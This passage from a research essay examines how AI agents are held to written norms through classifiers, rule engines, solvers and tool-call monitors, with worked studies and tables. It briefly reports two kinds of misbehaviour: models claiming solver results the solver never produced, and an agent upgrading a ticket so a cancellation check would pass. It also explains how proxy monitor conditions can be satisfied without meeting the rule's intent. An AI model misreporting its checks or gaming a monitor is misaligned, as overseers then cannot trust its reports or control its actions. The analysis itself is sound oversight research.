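Such disputes could be common even if both classifiers are fairly good. Suppose the receiver also has a personal-data classifier and a consent classifier, with the same error rates as the sender's but independent errors. Of the same thousand messages, 20 of which are violations, the sender holds back the 70 or so that its engine flags and sends the other 930. The receiver then flags about 52 of those, of which only two or three are real violations. So about 5% of the receiver's accusations would be correct, compared with 24% of the sender's alarms, because the sender has already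 removed most of the real violations.

Kim and colleagues found that models' errors are correlated, so the real number of accusations would probably be lower. If both agents use the same model and always get the same answers, there are no accusations, and the receiver also misses the three or so violations that the sender missed. Agents that never dispute a classification may therefore be applying their norms correctly, or may be making the same mistakes. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes frequent disagreement even among models from one company, OpenAI, in part because the company's written specification of how they should behave leaves room for interpretation.

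The disagreement matters more when agents act on the models' decisions. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* assumes an infallible oracle. Without one, an agent could incur a penalty for a message that its own copy of the rules had permitted. To predict the penalty, the agent would have needed to know how the receiver's model interprets the word "people", which it could not learn by checking the norm base more carefully.

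Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that people with different aims can sometimes cooperate because a term is left open, and that the cooperation breaks down when someone has to make the term precise. For example, two companies might both accept a norm against "harmful" messages, one thinking of fraud and the other also of insults. When their agents first disputed a rude e-mail, the companies would discover that they had never agreed on what the norm prohibited.

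The companies could use one classifier for both sides. This would settle the dispute, but whoever runs the classifier would decide what "harmful" means. Alternatively, the norm base could state whose answer counts for each predicate, which for consent would be Maria's.

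## Do explicit rules still help when a model decides every condition?

If two agents can follow the same norm base and still disagree about Maria's consent, a company may wonder why it needs the rules. It could instead give a language model the whole policy and the message, and ask whether the message breaks the policy. To see what the rules add, one would run the same model twice, once to answer the whole question alone and once to answer only the separate conditions, which a program then combines. Several 2026 studies come close to this comparison, although some give the rule-based run help that the model alone does not get.

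### Airline fees and office conduct

Nair and colleagues tested four models on questions from four domains, running each model alone and in a pipeline with the solver. A model working alone received the full policy and the question. In the pipeline, the model only filled in the facts, and the solver derived the answer. The table gives the share of exactly right answers.

| | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.3 70B | Granite 4.1 8B |
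|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees, model alone | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Airline baggage fees, with rules | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Income tax, model alone | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Income tax, with rules | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Basketball salary rules, model alone | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Basketball salary rules, with rules | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
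| Workplace conduct, model alone | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Workplace conduct, with rules | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The airline result is striking, but the comparison favors the rules. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model than any of the four tested, wrote the program, which the small models could not have done. The models working alone also wrote very short replies, averaging 63 tokens (words or pieces of words) for an airline fee and 28 for an income tax, which may have left them too little room to work out the answer. Still, a calculator alone would probably not close the gap. Nair and colleagues cite another team's test in which models translated the airline policy and the question into code, and the best of them, GPT-5.1, got 40% right.

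On workplace conduct, the rules made no consistent difference. The policy consists of simple prohibitions, such as not working under the influence of drugs, and the task is to classify a situation as safe or unsafe. Once the model has decided that somebody used drugs at work, the solver has nothing left to work out. Granite, the smallest model, classified an internal reminder that vaping before meetings breaks the rules as substance abuse, so the solver returned "unsafe". The pipeline also used about twice as many tokens as the bare question, whereas on airline fees it used a tenth as many.

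On income tax, the four models tie overall and at each of three levels of difficulty, with 58%, 28% and 7% right, which suggests a fault in something they share. When the researchers reworded the questions in six ways, such as adding distractions or a frustrated tone, the scores fell to between 24% and 29% and never rose above 31%. It looks as if the program can compute the right tax for only about 31% of the households, and every model reads the original questions well enough to reach that limit. Granite did make reading errors, and once copied gross receipts of \$29,314 as \$29,114, which changed the computed tax by \$1,956. But that question was among the hardest, where the program was usually wrong even without reading errors.

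### A tree for German incitement law

Von Cossel gave the model alone nearly the same material as the rules. He used 1,000 social media posts, for each of which two paid laypeople had answered 15 yes-or-no questions about the German provision on incitement to hatred. A formula had turned their answers into a label, punishable or not. He kept the 868 posts on which the two agreed, and had six models judge each post in three ways:

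1. a bare instruction to say whether the post is punishable;
2. a long prompt with the statute, a definition of each element and a description in words of how the elements combine, which told the model to reason step by step;
3. the logic tree, in which the model answers each leaf separately and a program combines the answers.

The table compares the tree with the long prompt. Precision again concerns the flagged posts, and recall the punishable ones.

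| | Tree: precision | Tree: recall | Long prompt: precision | Long prompt: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| o1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

For the first three models, precision with the bare instruction was between 0.34 and 0.37, so the long prompt helped only Mistral Large. The published figures imply that about 78 of the 868 posts were punishable, and that GPT-4o with the long prompt missed about one of them but wrongly flagged about 150 lawful posts. With the tree, it missed about 12 and wrongly flagged about 13. The tree is clearly better for a platform that deletes whatever the system flags. The choice is less obvious if a lawyer reads every flagged post, and von Cossel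 suggests using a plain prompt as a first screen and the tree as a second.

Von Cossel's explanation is that models drift from judging whether a post is punishable to judging whether it is offensive. Most of the models that judged the whole question at once flagged posts about Holocaust denial, sometimes only because the posts mentioned it. Denial is a crime under another subsection, which the task did not cover. The leaf questions keep the model to the elements of the right subsection.

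Part of the gain may come simply from flagging fewer posts. A conjunction raises few false alarms because every condition must be met, but, as von Cossel admits, a single wrong "no" is enough for a miss. With the tree, GPT-5 mini missed about 67 of the 78 punishable posts and was still "92% accurate", while a program that never flagged anything would have scored about 91%. Nobody has tested whether a prompt telling the models to flag only clear violations would similarly reduce false alarms and increase misses without any tree.

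The 868 posts are also the easier ones, because von Cossel left out the 132 on which the laypeople disagreed. A legal expert labelled a separate sample of 102 posts and found only nine punishable. GPT-4o's tree correctly flagged eight of the nine and wrongly flagged five others, a precision of 0.62, while GPT-5 mini's flagged none of the nine. Each punishable post changes recall by 11 points, so the sample is weak evidence about which model is best, but it suggests that 0.80 to 0.86 is optimistic for harder material.

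Von Cossel is affiliated with a Max Planck Institute and with the Rulemapping Group, the Berlin firm that gives the method its name. A legal researcher spent about three hours building the tree and another four or five refining it on some fifty other posts, and von Cossel describes no similar refinement of the prompts. The models are also old now, and a current one might flag fewer merely offensive posts when asked directly.

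### Clause by clause, or the whole policy at once

The cleanest way to measure what the logic contributes is to keep the model's reading of each condition and change only who combines the answers. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* does this with Logitext, a system in which a drafter marks the clauses of a policy and writes the logic between them as formulas. For each message, the model answers every clause separately and also gives a verdict on the whole policy. A solver combines the clause answers into a second verdict. If $A_{\text{clauses}}$ is the accuracy of the solver's verdicts and $A_{\text{whole}}$ that of the model's own, the logic contributes

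$$A_{\text{clauses}} - A_{\text{whole}}.$$

Across five content-moderation policies with 6 to 21 clauses each, the difference was large for small models and shrank as models got stronger. For any one model, it grew with the number of interacting clauses. Each policy had only 10 to 20 test messages, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single value.

They also ran Logitext with GPT-4o on ten other tasks, five from law and five from general language understanding, most with only two to five clauses. Logitext beat a prompt with a few worked examples on seven of the ten, but its losses were large. It scored 33% against 72% on a task about companies' supply-chain disclosures, and 59% against 87% on one about the timing of events. Averaged over the ten tasks, the prompt with examples was slightly ahead, 64% to 62%.

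The paper explains the losses in two ways. Sometimes the model misjudged a clause in isolation but reached the right verdict when it read the whole text. Sometimes the drafter had marked a list such as "x, y, and z" as conditions that must all hold, when they were meant as examples. The second fault is in the drafting, and a perfect classifier would have made it worse by correctly reporting that some of the examples were absent.

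Asking the model about each clause separately does make some faults easier to repair. The researchers ran each message through one policy 100 times with a small model, GPT-4.1 nano. For a given message and clause, its answers were nearly always all right or all wrong, and it repeatedly misread certain clauses, such as the one about gender, across messages. A drafter who sees this can reword the clause, whereas a wrong verdict on the whole policy would not have shown which words caused the error.

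### Exceptions to exceptions

Nested exceptions are where one would expect a rule engine to be most useful. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on an invented law about spacecraft crews. A crew member needs 500 flight hours and a licence ($A$), unless she is at least 60 ($B$), but the age exemption does not apply to orbital missions ($C$), and anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless ($D$). The requirement is met exactly when

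$$A \lor (B \land \lnot C) \lor D.$$

Someone aged 59 with 1,000 hours and no licence passes, because $D$ alone is enough. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected this person every time. It got seven of 68 scenarios wrong, and it failed all ten times when the researchers repeated each one. The models received the facts as a list of values, so they had nothing to classify, and the mistakes came from combining the conditions.

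Simpson and colleagues told Opus 4.6 to evaluate each exemption separately, but this did not fix the problem. The number of people it wrongly rejected fell from seven to four, while the number it wrongly accepted rose from zero to 20.

In April, however, Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 right under the same model name and with the same prompt. GPT-5.4 had already got all 68 right in March. On scenarios modelled on a construction insurance policy with five successive levels of exception, GPT-5.4 went from 56 of 58 in March to a perfect score in April, and Opus 4.7 also got a perfect score. The researchers then wrote 20 harder insurance scenarios, on which four configurations of leading models scored between 18 and 20. Newer models have come out since.

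Simpson and colleagues work with Aethis, the company that makes the engine they tested. The engine's 100% score on the main benchmark is weak evidence, because the answer key came largely from the same rules the engine runs. For the 20 harder scenarios, however, the researchers wrote down the expected answers, with reasons, before consulting the engine.

Their other test is closer to the grounding problem, because the model must first find the facts in a text. It uses 949 cases from nine tasks in LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks for language models. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts and the engine applied the rule, 94.8% of the answers were right, compared with 91.8% for Sonnet alone. Two small tasks account for most of the difference. One asks whether evidence is hearsay, which under American law roughly means a statement made out of court and offered to prove that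 what it asserts is true. The other asks whether a loan agreement contains a "J.Crew blocker", a clause that stops a borrower from moving intellectual property out of its lenders' reach. On these two tasks, Sonnet with the engine was right in 72 of 74 cases and Sonnet alone in 51.

Both tasks combine several conditions, and the researchers chose them because they matched the failure they were looking for. They also set aside the test cases for these tasks only in retrospect. The pipeline was right in only 8 more cases out of 850 on the six tasks they drew at random, most of which depend on recognising a single kind of clause.

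Simpson and colleagues also conclude from the change between March and April that a model's accuracy can shift without notice, while an engine's does not. This is a good argument for the engine when the facts arrive as typed values. When a model reads the facts from text, an unannounced update to the model can change the atoms, and the engine will apply the same rule to different inputs.

### Facts that nobody wrote down

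A solver can also apply a stricter standard than the people who rely on it. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a clause $P$ from a real non-disclosure agreement entails a statement $H$, contradicts it, or leaves it undetermined. In strict logic, $P$ entails $H$ if $P \land \lnot H$ cannot be true, and contradicts it if $P \land H$ cannot be true. When the researchers relabelled several hundred pairs by this standard, 89 that earlier annotators had marked as entailed or contradicted became undetermined.

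One clause extends the duties to everything a party discloses, whatever the form of the disclosure or its record. Most lawyers would conclude that confidential information may include what someone said aloud. But a solver will return "undetermined" until somebody adds the fact that speaking is a way of disclosing, which is not in the clause. Two annotators applying the strict standard agreed on 81% of the pairs, and most of their disagreements were about whether a conclusion needed such an unstated fact.

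Five models then translated clauses and statements into formulas, and a solver classified each pair. Although the labels followed the solver's own standard, this method beat simple prompting for only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 74.5% against 63.1%. For the other four it was between 6 and 23 points worse. Its typical error was to call an entailed statement undetermined, which happened in 15% to 27% of all cases for these four models and in 5% for Sonnet. Between 6% and 29% of the four models' translations were also unusable after three rounds of repair. Models that answered directly tended to make the opposite error, finding entailment where the strict standard did not support it, because they supplied the missing facts themselves.

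Sonnet got the highest score in the study, 83%, when the researchers gave it the formulas and asked it to run the solver and report the result. But all five models, including Sonnet, sometimes reported classifications that the solver did not produce when the researchers ran it. Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering and found it in 15% of cases for GPT-OSS and in more than half for Qwen, though that figure includes cases where the code was invalid. These answers were often right, but they were the model's guesses, so a company could not use them as proof of a formal check.

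How a program treats unstated facts depends on its logic. If nothing in the file mentions Maria's consent, a solver like the one Wang and colleagues used would find the violation undetermined. An answer set program like the one in Nair and colleagues' pipeline can treat whatever it cannot derive as false, and would then report a violation. Treating unstated consent as false is sensible, since the GDPR requires the company to be able to demonstrate consent. But the same default applied to "the recipient is a third party" would let through every message to an unknown address. Wang and colleagues suggest having the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle the question, and asking a lawyer about only those. In the example above, the lawyer would only have to confirm that speaking is a way of disclosing.

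### Finding the step that failed

A wrong verdict from a pipeline could come from the model's reading or from the formula. Running the rules again on correct inputs separates the two. Let $\hat a$ be the atoms the model supplied, $a$ the reference labels for the same atoms, $f$ the formula and $y$ the correct verdict. The test compares $f(\hat a)$ and $f(a)$ with $y$.

| Verdict from the model's atoms | Verdict from the reference atoms | Likely explanation |
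|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No error that affects this case |
| Wrong | Right | The model misclassified a pivotal atom |
| Wrong | Wrong | The formula, or one of the reference labels, is wrong |
| Right | Wrong | A misclassification happened to cancel another error |

Suppose the drafter formalized the norm about messages as $D \land \lnot C$, forgetting the third-party condition. The agent writes to a colleague that Tom is ill, without Tom's consent. With the reference atoms, the formula evaluates to a violation although the norm permits the message, so the formula is wrong. If the model had wrongly found consent, the verdict would have been right by accident, and a company that looked only at verdicts would have missed both errors.

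Over many cases, the same comparison shows how much accuracy could improve with better grounding. If a pipeline is right in 70 of 100 cases, and in 95 with the reference atoms, perfect grounding would gain 25 cases, and the remaining five need a better formula or better labels. Replacing one predicate's answers at a time with the reference ones shows which classifier to improve. Nair and colleagues did not report this test on their income tax questions, but the score with correct facts would probably stay close to 31%.

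They did make the substitution by hand for a few examples. In one, Granite had recorded a flight from Wuhan to Portland as a domestic American route, and correcting that fact raised the total from \$2,249 to the correct \$2,314. Chen and colleagues, whose circuit adds handwritten numbers, went further by feeding it correct labels and then deliberately corrupting them. Simpson and colleagues' main benchmark is half of the test, since it supplies the correct facts but no model's reading of them. Wang and colleagues kept the formulas fixed and changed what evaluated them, which isolates errors of inference.

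Von Cossel could also have scored the 15 elements that laypeople had labelled in every post, but he scored only the final verdict. Those labels would have revealed little about the tree, though, because each post's overall label was calculated from them with a fixed formula, so any tree with the same logic would reproduce that label perfectly. To test a formula, somebody has to decide the verdict independently of the elements, as a court does. The Dutch insolvency study has both kinds of label, but for only ten cases.

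For a vague atom, such as whether a debtor knew a payment would harm creditors, the verdict may change merely because the model and the annotator read the facts differently.

### Many easy conditions, or one hard one

Breaking a norm into conditions makes verdicts more accurate when a model is worse at combining the conditions than at deciding each one. Airline fees are the clearest case. The bag's weight and the flight's route are clear from the question, but the fee depends on how a dozen such facts interact. The hearsay and J.Crew tasks have fewer conditions but the same structure. When the task is to judge workplace conduct or recognize a single type of contract clause, the model makes only one judgment, and a program that passes it on can't make it more accurate.

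Breaking up a question can make the answer worse when one part depends on the others. A model that is given only one clause, or asked about only one element, may miss something in the rest of the text that would have corrected its answer, as GPT-4o apparently did on some of the Logitext tasks. When a provision's elements require weighing the writer's freedom of expression against public peace, splitting the question further might remove that comparison.

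The accuracy gain from a rule engine also shrinks as models get better at combining conditions, as both the Logitext measurements and the change in Opus 4.6 suggest. It would therefore be risky to adopt an engine today only because the models of early 2026 made errors with a third level of exceptions. An engine's other advantages, such as traceable verdicts, remain as models improve.

The norm about messages has three conditions, and any current model can evaluate $D \land T \land \lnot C$ without a rule engine. In Maria Keller's case, the verdict is only as good as the model's reading of "Feel free to tell people I'm out this week", with or without an engine. An engine does at least show whoever reviews the message that this was the sentence to check.

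## Can vague conditions be replaced by facts that software can check exactly?

A company could avoid interpreting Maria Keller's remark by deciding beforehand that only a signed entry in a register counts as consent, not a remark in an e-mail. A program can check whether an entry exists, so no model would have to work out whom Maria meant by "people". Designers who take this approach change the norm, or the setting in which the agent acts, until every condition concerns something that software already records.

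### "Counts as"

Philosophers have a standard form for rules that define what consent or a bid consists of: "X counts as Y in context C". In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle gives the examples that a ball kicked into a net counts as a goal and that uttering certain sounds counts as making a promise. He calls these rules constitutive and distinguishes them from regulative rules, which have the form "Do X". In *Status Functions and Institutional Facts*, he defends this distinction against Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala, who think that constitutive rules reduce to regulative ones. A norm base can use both kinds. "Don't disclose an illness without consent" is regulative, while "a signed entry counts as consent" is constitutive and fixes when the atom for consent is true.

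Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, who had earlier worked on the British Nationality Act program, gave "counts as" a formal treatment in 1996. They write $X \Rightarrow_s Y$ when X counts as Y in institution $s$. The subscript matters because a raised hand can buy a painting in an auction room and ask a question in a classroom. It also matters who acts: an auctioneer who says "sold" sells the painting, and a spectator who says it does not. In logics of this kind, the conclusion holds only inside the institution. If $X \Rightarrow_s Y$ and somebody with the power to do so does X, then

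$$D_s\,Y,$$

which means that Y is official in $s$. An entry in the register therefore makes it official in the company that Maria has consented. Whether she has consented in the sense that a court would use is a further question.

### Auctions without free text

Electronic institutions put this idea into software. Esteva, Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Norm Consistency in Electronic Institutions*, define every utterance as an expression $\iota(a, r, a', r', p, t)$: agent $a$ in role $r$ sends content $p$ to agent $a'$ in role $r'$ at time $t$, and $\iota$ gives the type of utterance, such as a request or a promise. The content has to come from a vocabulary that the designers fixed beforehand. The antecedent of a norm then contains only two sorts of condition. One states that somebody uttered an expression of a given form at a given stage, and the other compares numbers, strings or sets.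 A rule against bidding beyond one's credit could read:

$$\mathrm{uttered}\big(\text{auction}, w, \mathrm{commit}(b, \text{buyer}, a, \text{auctioneer}, \mathrm{take}(x, \mathit{price}), t)\big) \land \mathit{price} > \mathit{credit}_b \rightarrow \bot$$

Here $w$ is the stage of the bidding, $x$ is the box of fish and $\bot$ marks a violation. The message either has this form or does not, so nobody has to judge whether the buyer meant to bid. In Noriega's account, software called a governor accompanies each agent and stops every utterance that the conventions do not allow.

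People still make judgments before the bidding starts. The auction house in Blanes labels each box of fish with its weight, variety and quality. Scales can measure the weight, but somebody has to judge the quality by looking at the fish, and the software then treats the label as a fact. Noriega also doubts that such strict conventions suit every activity. Administrative procedures often leave officials some discretion, and medical protocols have to leave doctors room for atypical patients.

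### Conditions on tool calls

Agents built on language models produce free-form text, but they change things mostly by calling tools, which are functions such as "send e-mail" or "cancel reservation" that take named arguments. A program between the model and the tool can check each call, much as a governor checks an utterance. *LEANGUARD* (2026), for instance, decides whether to allow a call based on evidence such as the database state, the agent's earlier actions, what the user has seen and any prior authorization.

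Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes an assistant that must follow three policies. It must never e-mail personally identifiable information to anyone outside an approved list, never transfer more than a fixed sum to one recipient in a day, and send nothing further once the user has revoked its access. For the daily limit $c$, the program keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and it allows a transfer of $v$ only if

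$$\mathit{spent} + v \le c.$$

Revocation is a single recorded event. The e-mail policy is close to the norm about messages. A program can check exactly whether the recipient is on the approved list, but Ray leaves "contains personally identifiable information" to a fallible judge. The paper also proves which policies a program can enforce by checking each action before it happens, but that theorem takes the judge's answers as given.

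In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed 126 requirements from three test suites for agents, covering customer service, a car's voice assistant and medical records. They judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as comparing the user with the name on a ticket before cancelling it.

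Code can probably enforce a smaller share of the requirements in ordinary policies. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 test suites, of which 61% stated no safety requirements and another 24% stated only goals with undefined terms, such as refusing "anything unsafe". They drew two of their three sets of requirements from the few suites with verifiable rules. Models wrote the third set, on medicine, partly in response to a request for verifiable rules, yet code could enforce only 34 of its 57 requirements.

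### One cancellation policy, step by step

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) turns whole policy documents into conditions on recorded calls. For example, one airline rule says that an agent may cancel a reservation only if the passenger has not flown any part of it, and this becomes a five-step check.

1. A model proposes a formula from the policy text and the descriptions of the tools, and the researchers correct it by hand. The result is:

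$$\forall c{:}\,\mathrm{Cancel}\;\; \exists d{:}\,\mathrm{NoFlown}\;\big(d \prec c \,\land\, d.\mathrm{id} = c.\mathrm{id} \,\land\, d.\mathrm{result} = \mathrm{true}\big)$$

Every call $c$ that cancels a reservation must come after a call $d$ to the tool "no flights flown" that returned "true" for the same reservation.

2. As the agent works, the system logs each call with its arguments and its result.
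3. The agent looks up reservation RES123 and then tries to cancel it. The monitor adds the proposed call to the log provisionally and evaluates the formula. The log contains no call to "no flights flown", so the monitor blocks the cancellation and tells the agent which check is missing.
4. The agent calls "no flights flown" for RES123, which returns "true".
5. The agent tries to cancel again, and the monitor finds the earlier call and lets the cancellation through.

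The agent's model never judged whether the passenger had flown. That answer came from a tool.

SOTERIA can also express where a value came from. Suppose that a refund must derive from the reservation. The system keeps a provenance map that lists the tools whose results went into each variable. If the agent takes the price from a reservation lookup and computes the refund as half the price, the refund inherits the lookup as its source. An amount that the agent makes up has no source, so the monitor blocks the refund. The map records only the origin of the amount, so a refund of ten times the price would also pass this check.

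On 207 tasks with four models, SOTERIA produced no violations, whereas the best alternative broke a rule in 7% of tasks. The researchers counted violations with the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so the zero shows that the enforcement works but is much weaker evidence that the formulas capture what the airline wanted.

### Proxy conditions

A drafter who cannot check a vague condition exactly may replace it with a checkable one, called a proxy condition. He et al. publish all 98 of their formulas, several of which are proxies that differ in meaning from the words they replace.

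The shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate a customer before it cancels an order. The formula requires only an earlier call to one of two tools that find a customer by e-mail address or by name and postcode, so anyone who knows those details can pass the check. Another rule forbids deleting resources in production, the systems that real customers use, but the formula checks only for the letters "prod" in the name. It therefore blocks deletions in a test area called "product-demo" and allows them in a production system called "live". In one of the paper's example plans, travel insurance allows a passenger to cancel for health or weather reasons, but the formula checks only that the passenger is insured.

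Checking an argument against a fixed list of values can also depend on a classification by the model. Customers may cancel an order only because they no longer need the item or ordered it by mistake, and the formula checks that the "reason" argument is one of these two phrases. Suppose a customer writes that she found the lamp cheaper elsewhere, and the model enters "no longer needed". The check passes, but the model classified her reason when it filled in the argument.

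Hong and colleagues propose a proxy for a rule that an agent may not offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks. The program would block the compensation tool until the user's reply is exactly the word "compensation". It would turn away someone who writes "I want money for the delay", but it would accept the reply "compensation" to the agent's question "Would you like a new flight or compensation?", the kind of offer the rule was meant to prevent. Hong and colleagues describe the proxy as weaker but more precise and leave the choice to the engineers.

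A proxy's mistakes are easier to find than a model's, because the same input always gives the same result and a drafter can test awkward cases in advance, but they are also easier to exploit. In one of He and colleagues' runs without a monitor, an agent upgraded a reservation to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation. The published eligibility formula accepts any reservation that an earlier lookup shows as business class, so an agent could apparently satisfy it by upgrading the ticket, looking it up again and confirming that nobody had flown.

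### The norm about messages without a model

The recipient check in the norm about messages is already a lookup, and the other two atoms could become lookups too:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{thirdParty}(m) &\leftrightarrow \mathrm{to}(m) \notin \mathrm{Directory} \\
\mathrm{consented}(p,m) &\leftrightarrow \exists e \in \mathrm{Register}\,\big[e.\mathrm{person} = p \land e.\mathrm{purpose} = \mathrm{purpose}(m) \land e.\mathrm{signed} \le t < e.\mathrm{expires}\big] \\
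\mathrm{personalData}(m,p) &\leftrightarrow \exists r\,\big[r \leadsto m \land r.\mathrm{label} = \text{personal} \land r.\mathrm{person} = p\big]
\end{aligned}$$

Here $t$ is the time of sending, and $r \leadsto m$ means that something in message $m$ derives from record $r$. Suppose a personnel clerk recorded Maria's hospital stay and labelled the record as personal data about her. The scheduling agent reads the record and writes to the caterer. The label travels with the data, the caterer's address is not in the directory, and Maria has not signed a consent to telling suppliers why she is absent. The engine therefore reports a violation. Her remark about being out this week does not affect the result, just as a nod does not count as a bid in Blanes.

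All of these lookups can still be wrong in both directions:

| Atom | Alarm on a harmless message | Missed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Third party | A colleague reads her mail at a private address | A former employee's address is still in the directory |
| Consent | Maria agreed by telephone and nobody entered it | Maria signed because her manager was standing beside her |
| Personal data | "Please plan for eleven" (the number comes from absence records) | "The night porter drinks on duty" (the agent read it in an unlabelled e-mail) |

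The headcount is a problem because a result inherits the labels of everything used to produce it. The agent gets a headcount of eleven by leaving Maria out of a group of twelve because of her hospital record, so the number carries that record's label. The caterer needs the number, and blocking it protects nobody. To remove the label, someone has to judge that the number no longer reveals anything about her.

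Free text is harder still. When a model writes one sentence after reading forty records and e-mails, a program cannot reliably tell which of them the sentence draws on. The program can attach the labels of everything the model has read, so that nearly every message is labelled as personal data about many people, or it can attach none and miss the disclosure. Hong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that strict control of such flows is difficult. He and colleagues' formulas for sending e-mail do not attempt such control. They check that the subject and body are not empty and that the recipient's address contains "@".

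Somebody had to classify the record to label it when creating it. That person usually knew more about the case than a model that later sees one sentence, and correcting the record corrects every later use. But a wrong label spreads to every message, and one label cannot be right for every holder. In the Single Resolution Board case, the coded comments were personal data for the Board but might not have been for Deloitte. Using the register requires a similar judgment whenever the agent has to state the purpose of its message, unless the company ties each tool to one purpose.

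Crude labels can produce a larger share of false alarms than a language model would. In the earlier example, 20 of the thousand messages are violations and 800 contain no personal data. Suppose the register is exact, and the labels reveal 15 of the violations but also attach to 160 of the 800 harmless messages because of figures like the headcount. Then 15 of 175 alarms are right, or 9%, compared with 32% when a model with 95% sensitivity and specificity looked for personal data. The numbers are invented, but a real system of labels could easily be this crude.

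### Whose word is it?

In the fish auction, saying "mine" always makes a bid, because the auction house decides what a bid is. The company cannot define consent in this way. The philosopher Barry Smith raised a related objection in *The Construction of Social Reality*, an exchange with Searle about Searle's book of the same name. Searle had suggested that a blip on a computer disk could count as money. Smith replied that the blip represents money, and that Searle seemed to confuse the record of a thing with the thing. An entry in the register is likewise a record that Maria agreed. It does not show that she was free to refuse or knew what she was agreeing to, which the legal definition also requires.

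The company could still write its norm about register entries instead of consent. This would make the atom exact and may be a sensible policy. It would also end the disagreement between the scheduling agent and the caterer's agent about the word "people", provided both could read the register. But the norm would no longer protect an employee whose manager pressed her to sign, and better software would not change that.

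The remedy therefore works best when the rule's author has the authority to decide what a term covers and software already records its instances. A company can decide who counts as an approved supplier, which payments need a second signature and which checks must come before a cancellation. It can treat register entries as good evidence of consent and labels as good evidence of personal data, but they will sometimes be wrong. Software has little it can look up to identify harm. A drafter can forbid particular acts, such as payments above a limit, but a cruel sentence violates none of those prohibitions. Most of the requirements that Hong and colleagues could not turn into code also concern what an agent says, including its tone, whether it makes things up and the order in which it asks questions. Others contain phrases such as "explicitly asks" that take common sense to interpret.

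The company could go further and remove the free text. It would replace the scheduling agent's e-mail tool with a catering order form that has two fields, the date and the number of guests. Once somebody has decided that a headcount is harmless, the agent can send "eleven, Thursday" without any classification. But the form has no place to mention a guest's nut allergy. The company can add a box for nuts, then one for wheelchair access, but eventually someone will ask for a field for remarks. Whatever the agent writes there is free text again, and someone or something has to read it before it goes out.

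## Can narrower questions and decided cases make classification more reliable?

When an agent has to write free text, a company can keep the vague predicate and try to make it easier to ground. It can replace a broad question such as "Did she consent?" with several narrower ones, or tell the classifier how someone with authority decided similar cases.

### From one question to a program

*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) automates the search for narrower questions. It turns a written policy into a program in which small, cheap models answer predicates, mostly yes-or-no questions. Ordinary functions, called extractors, count things or pick out passages. Python code chooses which question to ask about which passage and combines the answers. The small model receives only the question and the passage and returns only a label, so each question has to contain the definitions it needs.

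Under one policy, a customer-support agent should pass a customer to a human once the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times. The task is to judge whether the agent acted correctly. One program first asks the model whether the customer made at least three such requests. It then shows the model only the agent's last reply and asks whether that reply connects the customer with a human. The program returns "true" if the two answers match.

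The search for such a program goes as follows:

1. The program starts as a single question, the whole policy, applied to the whole input. The researchers supply 39 to 103 examples per task, whose verdicts people have labelled.
2. The small model runs the program on these examples. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes each wrong verdict and works backwards through the code to find which answers would have had to be different.
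3. Opus 4.8 revises the program. It may reword or split a question, give a counting task to an extractor, or rewrite the code, but it must justify each change by a clause of the policy.
4. Opus 4.8 writes counterexamples, new inputs on which the revised program probably departs from the policy. Some target a single question and others the way the code combines the answers.
5. Another instance of Opus 4.8, the teacher, labels each counterexample by applying the full policy, without seeing the label its writer intended. The example joins the pool only if the two labels agree.
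6. The search repeats steps 2 to 5 for at most eight rounds and returns the program that scored best on the original human-labelled examples.

In one task, about a fitness app's coaching messages, an intermediate program asked in a single question whether a message was actionable, non-judgmental, safe, relevant to the user and free of gamification. Another program that the search produced split these criteria into five separate questions. Both programs used code to count words and sentences.

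Mazza and Levi tested the method on four tasks. "Coaching" is auditing an automatic critic of those fitness messages, and "escalation" is the customer-support task. "Plan" is checking whether a research agent's plan, which appears inside a very long log, mentions only tools the agent has. "Tiles" is identifying which tiles on a financial dashboard a user means, and its score is the average overlap between the chosen tiles and the right ones. Each optimized prompt in the table is the better of two automatic rewrites of the policy.

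| | Coaching | Escalation | Plan | Tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, plain policy | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, optimized prompt | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, SCOPE program | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, plain policy | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, optimized prompt | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, SCOPE program | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
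| GPT-5.5 with reasoning, plain policy | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning, plain policy | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

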